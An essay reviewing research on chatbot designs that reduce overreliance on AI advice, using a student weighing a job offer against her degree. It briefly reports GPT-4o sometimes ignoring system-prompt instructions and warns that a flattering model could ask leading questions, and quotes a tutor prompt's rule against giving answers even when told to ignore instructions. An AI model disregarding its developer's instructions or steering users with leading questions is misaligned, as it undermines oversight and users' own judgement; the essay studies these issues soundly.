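The chatbot can ask for the user's own view before it gives an opinion. If the student first writes that she is inclined to leave, mainly for the money, she is more likely to notice where the advice differs from her own view. A system prompt can tell the model to ask, but an app can require her to answer first by hiding the advice until she has typed something.

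Clarifying questions about a user's circumstances, such as whether she has a grant to repay, mainly give the model information, so they can improve its advice even if answering them doesn't make her think harder. Developers usually request them in the system prompt, and the model asks them before it advises.

A reply can also give options with trade-offs instead of a recommendation. It might describe taking the job, staying, and asking for a year's leave, and what she would gain and give up with each. With no recommendation to accept, she has to choose for herself, which means deciding how much a wage matters to her. A system prompt can make this the default for big decisions, and any user can ask for it in a message.

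Some questions make users test a claim they have made. For example, "What has your tutor done that makes you think he has given up on you?" prompts a student to re-examine her evidence, which may be one short email. *Questions* (2025) sets out a taxonomy of such questions, inspired partly by Socratic questioning, for a proposed "reflection machine" that would question people about a pending decision. Each question depends on a particular claim, so these questions belong in individual replies.

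Delaying the answer gives the user time to form a view first. The interface has to impose the delay, because the model doesn't control when the app displays its text. Experiments use delays of seconds, but waiting overnight would be more sensible for a decision with a two-week deadline.

The chatbot can suggest a small, reversible next step, such as emailing the registry to ask about a year's leave. This limits the damage if the advice is wrong, and the registry's answer may change the student's mind. It can protect her even if she does no extra thinking. A system prompt can require such a suggestion whenever a decision is hard to undo.

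Finally, the chatbot can name a kind of person to consult. "Ask the university's money adviser whether you'd have to repay your grant" is harder to ignore than "Talk to someone you trust" because it tells her whom to see and what to ask. The adviser may also know things that the chatbot doesn't. A university that runs its own chatbot could list the right offices in the system prompt.

Models don't always follow instructions in a system prompt, so these are less dependable than features of an interface. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o occasionally recommended particular investment funds despite being told not to. A student who says "just tell me what to do" may get a verdict from a model that its developer instructed to ask questions, but if the interface hides the answer, asking won't reveal it.

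### Two replies to the student

A plain verdict might read:

> Take the job. Openings like this are rare, you already know the team, and your tutor has clearly given up on you. Your university will hold your place for two years, so you can always go back.

The next version uses three of the designs, together with stated confidence:

> I'd ask your university for a year's leave before you give up your place. I'm fairly sure about that because it keeps both options open, but I'm much less sure that you should take the job. Would you have to repay a grant if you left this year? If so, I'd probably suggest staying until the summer. You also say your tutor has given up on you. What has he said or done? I think the university holds places for two years, but I could be wrong. Emailing the registry to ask about that limit and a year's leave would be a good first step, since it commits you to nothing.

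The first reply expresses the same confidence throughout. The second is firm about asking for leave, which would be good advice whatever she says next, but tentative about the job. It doesn't put a percentage on either recommendation.

The question about the grant is the clarifying question. The reply also explains how her answer would change the advice, so she can use that information even if she never writes back. The question about her tutor prompts her to test a claim that the first reply had repeated as fact. The email is the reversible step, and it is also how she learns that the limit is one year.

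These changes have drawbacks. The second reply is about three times as long, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone can make an answer more convincing. The reply also gives her two questions to answer when she asked only one.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt doctors' quick judgements. Medical researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted them to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

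Each person tried two of several set-ups. The conventional ones showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one version added a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs made people choose before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
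| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but on the questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. The designs also didn't improve results overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with the conventional designs and 67% with the forcing ones. Buçinca and colleagues don't report testing that difference, but it suggests that people also lost some of the benefit of good advice.

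The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, and adding a confidence figure to the explanation made no significant difference either. Each design had only a few dozen users, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Questions in place of explanations

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid. Some saw an AI's explanation of what was wrong with a statement, and others saw the same kind of information phrased as a question. People spotted flawed statements significantly better with the questions than with the explanations or no feedback. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want more information before deciding.

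The AI in this experiment was always right, so every question about a flawed statement pointed to a real flaw. A mistaken or flattering model could also produce leading questions, such as "Isn't a wage worth more than a degree you find dull?", which gives a verdict in the form of a question. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance that draws on Danry's study, recommends the technique but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them on their own users.

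An explanation can also start from what the person probably thinks. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared one-sided explanations with ones that contrasted the AI's reasoning with a likely human answer. The contrastive explanations improved people's decision-making skills without making their decisions less accurate. A chatbot might tell the student, "You may be assuming that you can go back whenever you like, but universities usually set a limit." She could then check for a time limit in her next decision without asking the chatbot.

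Those tasks had right answers. In *Thinking Assistants*, Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) studied a question closer to the student's, asking 80 people whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more to them over the next five years. One group wrote their thoughts in an empty text box. The other three groups each used a different chatbot, which either asked questions, gave advice, or did both. People reflected more often with the chatbot that combined questions and expert knowledge than with either of the other chatbots.

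The result supports asking and advising together, as in the second reply to the student. But each group had only 20 people. Park and colleagues also measured how people thought during the session, not whether they were later happy with their choices, and a chatbot that asks people to reflect will naturally receive more reflective messages.

Park and colleagues then released a chatbot for people considering graduate school and studied 223 conversations. Users responded positively to about 65% of its replies. Most came expecting direct answers, and those who kept asking for them engaged about half as much as those who went along with its questions. Park and colleagues see this as a benefit of the questions, but people who disliked being questioned may simply have left early.

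### Building on the user's own reasoning

Reicherts and colleagues tested a more demanding version of asking for the user's view first. They had 21 people, most of them experienced investors, build a portfolio of funds for an imaginary cautious investor. Each participant used two kinds of AI help, in random order. In one, the AI recommended funds. In the other, the participant wrote out a plan with reasons, and the AI inserted comments about risks and gaps.

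| | AI recommends funds | AI comments on the person's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Felt confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Gained new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Found the AI helpful | 71% | 81% |

People were therefore more confident in the recommended portfolios beforehand but less pleased with them afterwards. However, the study had so few participants that the confidence figures differ by only four people, and Reicherts and colleagues deliberately ran no significance tests. Portfolios became slightly more diversified across countries with the comments and across industries with the recommendations. Participants were evenly split over which AI they preferred.

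Nine extra minutes would be very little time for deciding whether to leave a degree, though too much for choosing a flashcard app. A bigger problem is that the student may not be able to write a useful plan. The investors knew their subject, but she has never left a degree before and doesn't know that her grant matters. Comments on her plan would have to point out what is missing, but the investors got fewer new ideas from comments than from recommendations.

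Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried to make people notice how much they take from an AI. In their main experiment, 47 people wrote about a short story, and those who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts more like it. Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that shows writers, as they type, how closely their text resembles the AI's. A similar tool for advice could show the student which of her reasons for leaving first appeared in the chatbot's messages. Welzel and Vincent have so far tried their editor with only four students, who thought aloud while using it. The editor seemed to make them more aware of what they had reused, but nobody has measured whether it reduces reliance on AI.

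### Clarifying questions can lower people's guard

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found a drawback to clarifying questions, which seem the safest design because they improve the advice and take little effort to answer. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock, with a list of requirements. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then saw three plans, one for each decision. Two of the plans broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the deadline was one week.

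| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a sound plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Pointed out the fault in a faulty plan | 38% | 30% |

The questions made people more satisfied and more likely to feel that the assistant understood them. All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the last. People accepted both sound and faulty plans more often when the assistant asked questions. The gap between the two acceptance rates hardly changed, at 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so people were no better at telling good plans from bad.

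Some of that is reasonable, because the plans made after the questions reflected people's stated preferences and gave them fewer reasons to ask for changes. But personalisation alone can't easily explain which faults people missed. Among those who had answered questions, 60% accepted a plan whose fault was in a part the questions had covered, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. They pointed out 23% of the faults in parts the questions had covered and 37% of the others. If a chatbot asks the student about money, she may be less likely to notice a mistake about her finances than one about a subject it never raised.

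Zheng and colleagues planted the same number of faults for both groups, so their experiment leaves out the main benefit of clarifying questions, which is that a chatbot that asks about the grant should give bad advice less often in ordinary use. On these figures, questions would have to prevent about a quarter of faulty replies to keep people from accepting more of them than they would without questions. Asking about a repayable grant could well prevent that many, but asking whether she prefers mornings probably couldn't.

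The finding also applies to the chatbot's second reply to the student. She may read it less carefully once she has answered the question about her grant, so the chatbot should repeat its doubt about the two-year limit there rather than assume she remembers it.

### When caution spreads to good advice

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared several interventions for language-model advice in a single experiment. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the contents of jars in two photographs. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had selected to be good or bad, and answered again.

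One group saw the plain advice. Another saw it with a disclaimer to verify it and adapt it to their situation. A third saw it with the model's less certain words shaded red or pink. The last group got an argument that led towards the answer without stating it, as some AI tutors give hints instead of solutions.

The first two columns of figures below are for the logic questions and count only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The last two are calculated from the first two and show the share of cases in which people would rightly follow or reject the advice if 50% or 80% of it were good.

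| Advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice | Right choices, half good | Right choices, 80% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55% | 62% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64% | 68% |
| Doubtful words shaded | 52% | 62% | 57% | 54% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Shading the words and leaving out the answer both made people reject significantly more bad advice. Both also seemed to make people follow good advice less often, although on these questions the drops could be due to chance. If the drops are real, both designs help when the AI is wrong half the time, as it was in the experiment, and do harm when it is right 80% of the time. A developer who tested them only on difficult questions would then wrongly conclude that they help users of an ordinary chatbot.

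The jar experiment provides firmer evidence that leaving the last step to people can lead them to reject good advice. Counting any move towards the AI's estimate as following it, people followed 91% of the good advice when it was stated plainly and 67% when they had to do the last calculation themselves. Having to do the calculation also raised the share of bad advice they rejected from 15% to 43%. Some people apparently decided that the advice wasn't worth the effort, whatever its quality.

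Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, and only on the logic questions. This suggests that blanket warnings can help. But each person saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect that people who see the same warning under every answer would learn to ignore it. Participants also had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, which is one of Buçinca's forcing designs, so the disclaimer may work less well for people who go straight to the chatbot.

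A general reminder about AI can have a similarly broad effect. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 people in India and the United States write short personal essays with AI suggestions. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values on subjects such as trust and religion, either alone or next to their own. Seeing the AI's values reduced the AI's share of the essay by an average of 20%. Only people who saw the AI's values alone also wrote more distinctive essays than those who saw no chart.

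Most of the suggestions were neutral with respect to the values in the chart, so people were using the AI less in general, not just rejecting biased suggestions. This is probably an improvement in a personal essay, because only the writer knows their favourite food. The same wariness would be less helpful to a student who needed sound advice about university rules.

### Who likes these designs, and who benefits

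People often like the effortful designs less. In Buçinca's experiment, they rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the conventional ones, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they trusted and preferred least. However, the average difference in preference was small (3.62 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for the others) and could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues found that people considered the advice less helpful with any of the three interventions. Shading the words also made the advice seem less accurate and left people less confident.

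This drawback can be avoided. Reicherts and colleagues describe an earlier study of pilots choosing an airport to divert to. The pilots accepted software that highlighted problems at nearby airports more readily than software that recommended an airport, and they over-relied on it less often. Zheng's participants were more satisfied when the chatbot asked questions. People seem to dislike designs that withhold help or make it harder to get, and to like designs that make the help fit them better.

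A company that chooses designs by user ratings would therefore tend to drop hidden answers and delays and keep clarifying questions, which led people to check less. To avoid this, it would need to measure separately how often users catch mistakes.

These designs may also mostly help people who already enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues divided their participants at the midpoint of a short questionnaire about this trait. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share who got the whole task right from 2% to 11% in the group that enjoyed thinking more. In the other group, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a statistically significant increase.

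But on the first half of the task, finding the right ingredient, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Buçinca and colleagues also analysed the groups separately, and a significant result in one group alone doesn't show that the two groups differ. The inequality is plausible, since someone who dislikes reflection can answer any prompt with "not sure". But this evidence for it is weak. Oddly, only the people who enjoyed thinking rated the forcing designs lower.

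Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the most demanding designs for the few decisions where they would help most. For a chatbot, that means judging how hard a decision would be to undo. It could answer a question about module choices directly, but ask for the student's own view before discussing whether to drop out. For decisions that are hard to undo, it could also suggest a reversible step or a named adviser. These suggestions require less reflection, so they might also help people who skip the questions, but none of the experiments described here tested them.

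### What careers coaches are trying

Careers professionals already use several of these designs. Pearson's *AI in Career Guidance*, a set of slides on the website of the UK's Career Development Institute, contains prompts that a coach or client can paste into ChatGPT. Pearson, who teaches career development and coaching at the University of Warwick, wrote the prompts after tests of AI coaching sequences revealed several problems.

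The ethics and safeguarding block tells the model to avoid praise, ask one question at a time, say "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, and suggest a break or human support if the client seems stuck. Other blocks set how strongly the model challenges the client, or have it review a plan in terms of facts, risks, open questions or alternatives. Because a chatbot can drift from its role, a mid-session block restates that role and offers the client a chance to pause. The closing block has the model summarise what the client has agreed to do and point again to sources of support.

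The closing block addresses Pearson's worry that a chatbot could keep someone thinking and planning without ever acting, because its sessions don't end after an hour as a human coach's do. The experiments mostly overlook this danger. The student has two weeks, and if she spends them answering thoughtful questions and never emails the registry, the autonomy prompts will have made her decision worse.

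The blocks are sensible, but Pearson's slides give no results on whether they work. Pearson invites practitioners to join action research, in which people try a tool in their own work and revise it as they go. This could show coaches which instructions the model fails to follow and which questions annoy clients. They would need a randomised comparison with an ordinary chatbot to find out whether clients make better decisions.

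## Trials of AI help with students

Researchers have run randomised comparisons of AI help in schools and universities, but careers coaches still lack such comparisons. Teachers can also take the chatbot away and set an exam to measure directly what students lose by relying on AI. If a prompt keeps students thinking, those who practised with it should do better in that exam than those who practised with a plain chatbot.

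### A plain chatbot and one that only gives hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports the best-known of these trials. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum.

Each session began with a teacher reviewing a topic. Students then practised on a set of problems and sat an exam without any help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with books and notes only, with a chatbot built on GPT-4 ("GPT Base"), or with the same chatbot under a more protective prompt ("GPT Tutor").

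| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Each chatbot's score is the first group's average plus the chatbot's estimated effect. In relative terms, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no significant effect on exam scores.

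An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes both prompts. The GPT Base prompt also had an instruction to tutor the student through the problem, but it added one to follow the student's instructions carefully. Students most often asked just for the answer.

GPT Tutor's prompt required the model to ask students to show their work and say where they were stuck, and not to help until they did. The model then had to give as little information as possible, adding more only if they still struggled. It was never allowed to give the full solution, even if a student told it to ignore its instructions. If a student produced the right answer unaided, the model had to confirm it and ask for an explanation.

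For each problem, the prompt also included the correct solution, the likely mistakes and how to respond to them. For one problem about parallel lines, it told the model to start by asking what the student knew about the lines' slopes.

GPT Base had no such notes, and it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for answers. Bastani and colleagues nevertheless think it harmed students mainly because they copied from it, not because it taught them mistakes. On practice problems where GPT Base was more prone to errors of logic, students did worse, but they did not do significantly worse on the matching exam problems. If they had been learning its reasoning, they should have done worse on those too. If this explanation is right, a more accurate chatbot would have raised their practice scores further and still left them unprepared for the exam.

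GPT Tutor prevented the loss. Its students scored more than twice as well in practice as those with books, but learned no more. Students also misjudged the effect. The GPT Base group didn't think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor group believed they had done significantly better in the exam.

### Asking for the answer or asking for help

Adults can show a similar loss after 15 minutes, even when the AI's answers are correct. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and its prompt included the solution to each problem. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems.

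In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of those last problems, compared with 74% of people who never had it. This may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the AI helped weaker participants avoid exclusion. A second experiment, with 585 people, screened participants using a test taken before the AI was available. The gap was smaller, 71% against 77%, but still statistically significant. People who had used the AI also skipped more problems in both experiments, although the difference in the second could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

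The averages hide large differences in how people used the AI in the second experiment.

| How people said they used the AI | Number of people | Solved the last problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% |
| Had no AI | 277 | 77% |

Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked it for answers may have been less motivated from the start, although the groups did about equally well on the first test. Everyone also earned the same amount however many problems they solved, so they had less reason to learn than a student with an exam to pass.

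A plain chatbot can even help. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, some with access to ChatGPT and some without. In a test straight afterwards, without AI, those who had had access scored about 63%, compared with 56% for the others. A week later the scores were 54% and 50%, a difference that could be due to chance.

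These students had little to gain by finishing early, and most of those who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. Only 9% of users had it do the work for them throughout. This group's first essays scored far above those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone when they wrote unaided a week later. The group had fewer than ten people, so this result is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the pattern in the Turkish school.

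The most direct test of an autonomy prompt is to give everyone the same AI and vary only how they are steered to use it. Contractor and Reyes identified six such experiments, including the Turkish one, and in four of them steering raised later test scores. They report the gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

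Steering how students use a chatbot usually helps them learn, but it can also change how they use it without improving what they learn. Students who used GPT Tutor scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in the exam than those who used GPT Base. Written guidance for learners raised scores by 0.22 standard deviations in one experiment, and requiring students to take notes raised them by 0.13 to 0.14 in another. A structured sequence of prompts produced a much larger gain of 0.78. In one of the other two experiments, students learned no more from a tutor that guided them step by step than from ChatGPT. In the other, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam scores.

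### Study modes and classroom tutors

Companies now offer this kind of steering as a feature. ChatGPT's study mode instructs the model to guide students through a problem and check their understanding. OpenAI tested two versions with college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics, and reported early results in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). Technical problems cut into some students' study time before the neuroscience exam.

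Google's equivalent, Guided Learning, is a feature of its Gemini chatbot. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial in which teachers in Sierra Leone used it in half of their mathematics lessons, with students working in pairs. About 76% of Gemini's messages contained a guiding question and only 2% gave a direct solution. Students rarely tried to get answers out of it. Those who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Google and Fab AI say this pattern is common in educational technology and hope to reverse it.

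*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI tools that university teachers designed themselves. The researchers randomly assigned classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics, to start using the tools immediately or a term later. Many teachers built tools that coached students by asking them questions or tutored them as they practised, and most teachers required students to attempt a problem before seeing the answer. The researchers measured learning with exams that students took without AI.

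*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested an AI tutor called Medly with school students revising for GCSE science, a set of British exams. Among the 644 who took the final test, those with Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. This result needs some caution because 33% of the control group and 28% of the Medly group left before the final test, so the students who stayed may have differed between the groups. The table compares the other three trials.

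| Trial | Students | Length | Compared with | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over 300 | A 40-minute session before each exam | Web search and YouTube, without AI | About 15% higher in microeconomics, no clear difference in neuroscience |
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 | Eight weeks | Ordinary lessons | 0.26 standard deviations higher |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 | At least one term | Classes that had not yet started using the tools | 0.32 standard deviations higher |

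These are worthwhile gains, and the two largest trials lasted for weeks or months. But their margins of error are wide, so the true effect could plausibly be as low as 0.03 standard deviations in Sierra Leone and 0.06 in the university trial. OpenAI and Google were also testing their own products.

The four trials show that AI tutoring can beat studying without it, which is useful to a school deciding whether to buy it. But none of them compared a tutor that asks questions with a plain chatbot, so they can't show that the questions caused the gain. In Sierra Leone, for example, teachers also planned each lesson around Gemini and led a class discussion afterwards. Li and colleagues say that even with 7,200 students, their trial was too small to separate the effects of different designs.

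*StudentBench* (2026), which analysed results from 2,383 students, found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions modelled on the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions. The AI tutors used two simple prompts, one for planning lessons and one for teaching. For someone who can't afford a human tutor, this comparison with human tutors is more relevant than the one with books.

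Students' opinions would be a poor substitute for these tests. Li and colleagues found that the AI tools raised exam scores without changing course ratings or engagement. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had worked without ChatGPT thought it would have raised their scores in the later test by about 25 percentage points, but the actual gain was about four points.

### What remains after a conversation about fake news

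In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide whether news headlines and their pictures were real or AI-made. This task is closer to everyday judgement than school exercises, which test whether people can repeat a method. In each session, people first judged some items alone, then discussed the same items with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items alone. Sixty-seven people completed all three sessions over four weeks.

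Accuracy on the items people discussed rose by about 21 percentage points, and people who started with the wrong answer changed their minds in 81% of conversations. But accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people got worse at spotting fake items.

Rani and colleagues interpret this decline partly as short-term dependence on the AI, or tiredness after using it. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had talked to the chatbot, fell less, and that drop could be due to chance. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that people learned to detect fakes, but much weaker evidence that the AI made them worse at it. No group did the same task for a month without AI, so boredom could explain some of the decline.

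The chatbot was also designed to persuade people rather than teach them. An exploratory analysis linked guiding questions to better accuracy at the start of sessions, and giving the answer immediately to worse accuracy. The researchers examined many conversational strategies, so a few such links could easily arise by chance, and none of them shows cause and effect. A proper test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks guiding questions or one that gives the answer immediately.

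A corrected belief can last after the conversation ends, even if the person gains no lasting skill. Rani and colleagues cite earlier research in which talking to an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Suppose a chatbot convinces the student with the job offer that her university will hold her place for one year, not two. She may remember this when she needs it but be no better at spotting the next false claim about a rule.

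### Why advice is only partly like tutoring

A mathematics tutor succeeds when the student no longer needs one, but someone choosing between a degree and a job may only need to choose well once. If a chatbot helps her reach a good decision that she couldn't have reached alone, it has succeeded, even if she doesn't learn to make such decisions herself.

For a choice like this, the practice scores in the Turkish trial are arguably a better guide than the exam scores, because they measure how well people do while they have help. Both chatbots improved practice scores. A study of advice that tested only what people could do afterwards without AI might therefore make a useful adviser look unhelpful.

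But some months after accepting the job, the student will have to notice that her right to return is about to expire, and a chatbot that only answers questions won't remind her. If she understands why the limit matters, she is more likely to put the date in her calendar. She also needs to understand enough to question the advice. Bastani and colleagues concluded that their students either couldn't detect GPT Base's mistakes or didn't make the effort, and a person who knows nothing about university rules is in much the same position.

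The loss of persistence that Liu and colleagues report could matter too, because someone used to instant answers might give up sooner on dull reading such as a university's regulations. Short exercises in fractions and reading can't show whether this happens, but researchers could test it by asking people to look up a rule for themselves after a session with a chatbot.

GPT Tutor's rule against giving answers would make little sense for much of this advice. If a student asks how long the university holds a place and the chatbot has the answer, it should tell her, because making her guess would only waste her time. And no teacher can write the correct solution to "should I leave?" into the prompt.

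A university could still borrow the list of common mistakes. Its advisers have seen many students leave and know what those students tend to overlook, such as a grant they must repay or a deadline for requesting leave. The advisers could write down each oversight, with a question that would reveal it. The chatbot would then ask about the grant without having to work out that something was missing.

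### Advice on courses, rules and deadlines

Teachers in 25 of the classes in Li and colleagues' trial built tools to help students find course material and handle logistics. One teacher noticed that fewer students emailed about logistics or came to office hours. This saves everyone time when the tool is right, but a student who is given a wrong deadline also misses a conversation in which someone might have corrected it.

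The trial measured exam results, so it can't show how often these tools got a rule or a date right. When the researchers asked students what they disliked about the tools and how to improve them, about one in ten of the 1,157 who answered mentioned accuracy.

A university could measure this itself, because it knows the correct answers. Staff could take a few hundred questions from its regulations, add some that the regulations don't answer and some whose answers changed recently, and count how often the chatbot answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines to answer. They should separately count the mistakes that would make a student lose a place or a grant. The same test would show whether any confidence the chatbot states is calibrated.

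Study plans are harder to mark. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes AI mentoring for disadvantaged students that focuses on strategy and reflection. The AI is not allowed to give answers and has rules for passing problems to a person. The study concludes that such a mentor can help students manage their own learning, and it calls for longer follow-up to see whether the benefit lasts. Managing one's own learning is a skill, so the tutor's aim of making students independent later suits it better than it suits a single choice of course.

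A chatbot could also steer some groups towards particular subjects. *Responsible AI Toolkit for student coaching*, an online guide for people who design AI coaches, lists social and gender bias among the risks. It also warns that advice may assume a student's parents went to university, and recommends checking whether the coach misadvises international students. An evaluator could test for such bias by sending the same message many times, changing only the student's sex or family background, and comparing the recommended subjects. Some differences would be justified. For example, an international student may need a course that meets visa conditions. But a chatbot would have no good reason to suggest engineering to Daniel and not to a girl with the same grades and interests.

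The toolkit also proposes that the coach tell students how confident it is, as in the sample reply "I'm about 70% certain, but please verify this deadline on the official website." It suggests teaching students what such phrases mean and adding a button that connects them to a human adviser. But it names no author or organisation and reports no evaluation of its proposals.

It also doesn't explain where the 70% would come from. If a developer puts that sentence in the prompt as an example, the model may copy the figure whether it has just read the rule or is guessing. Students who found that nearly all the "70%" deadlines were right would soon stop checking them.

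## Trials of AI advice on careers, health and relationships

Exams can measure what students learned with a chatbot's help, but to study whether someone chose well between a degree and a job, researchers have to let people discuss their own problems with a chatbot and contact them again weeks later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind from the AI Security Institute, a research body within the UK government.

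### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

In July 2025 the institute recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they thought they had chosen the wrong career path. Eight of the nine randomly assigned groups then spent 20 minutes discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o, while the ninth, the control group, talked to it about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed any advice from the conversation.

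The eight advice groups covered every combination of three changes to the model's instructions:

- *Safety*: a short instruction to keep the user safe, or a long list of good practice.
- *Actionability*: permission to give any kind of advice, or an instruction to make it specific and practical.
- *Personalisation*: no background information, or the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers.

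| Group | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Hobby conversation | 59.5% |
| Personal advice, all eight groups | 75.6% |
| Personal advice, without background information | 73.6% |
| Personal advice, with background information | 77.7% |

Of the three changes, only personalisation clearly affected how often people followed the advice. By topic, the rate was 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. All three figures are below the overall rate of 75.6%, which Luettgau and colleagues don't explain, so the ranking is more dependable than the exact percentages.

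These rates are high, but they depend on what people meant by "followed". Nobody checked what participants did, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped for it. GPT-4o also gave advice in the control group's conversations about hobbies, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and most people in that group said they had followed it. Hobby tips may be easy to follow, or many people may say yes to this question whatever they have done. The difference between the groups, about 16 percentage points, is therefore better evidence that people act on advice about personal problems than the 75.6% alone.

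Luettgau and colleagues also had a language model rate the stakes of each conversation's main advice, based on how much it could change the person's life, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. More than 60% of people followed advice with high or very high stakes. The researchers conclude that people rely on AI no less when the stakes are higher. This is worrying for someone in the student's position, but the evidence doesn't fully support it. The estimated effect of higher stakes was slightly negative, and its margin of error only just included zero. People who described their problem as very severe also followed advice least often, although 62% of them still did. Few people could change careers in three weeks, so someone advised to find a new job may have counted a single application as following the advice.

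The trial also didn't count good and bad advice separately. If nearly all the advice was sound, a 75.6% rate of following it is a good result.

To protect participants from bad advice, a second model, trained on examples rated by professionals, checked every reply before participants saw it, and GPT-4o rewrote any that looked harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. This is reassuring about blatantly bad advice, but the filter looked for departures from professional best practice, and the professionals often disagreed about the examples. A warm, sensible-sounding recommendation to take a job could easily have passed, even if the person had a grant to repay that nobody had mentioned.

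### A safety prompt that made no difference

The longer safety instructions included something close to an autonomy prompt. They required the model to make decisions "collaboratively with the user" without forcing any on them, and to help the user think deeply about the problem. The model also had to check that it had understood, give only evidence-based advice, and refer people to an expert when it lacked the expertise to help.

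GPT-4o made slightly fewer suggestions under the safety instructions, but people followed its advice about as often. Each of the three changes was tested by comparing two halves of the advice groups, with about 1,000 people in each half. That was just enough to detect the four-point effect of personalisation, so the safety instructions probably didn't change how often people followed the advice by much more than four points. The instructions also didn't measurably reduce the number of potentially harmful replies, but there were so few that a reduction would have been hard to detect.

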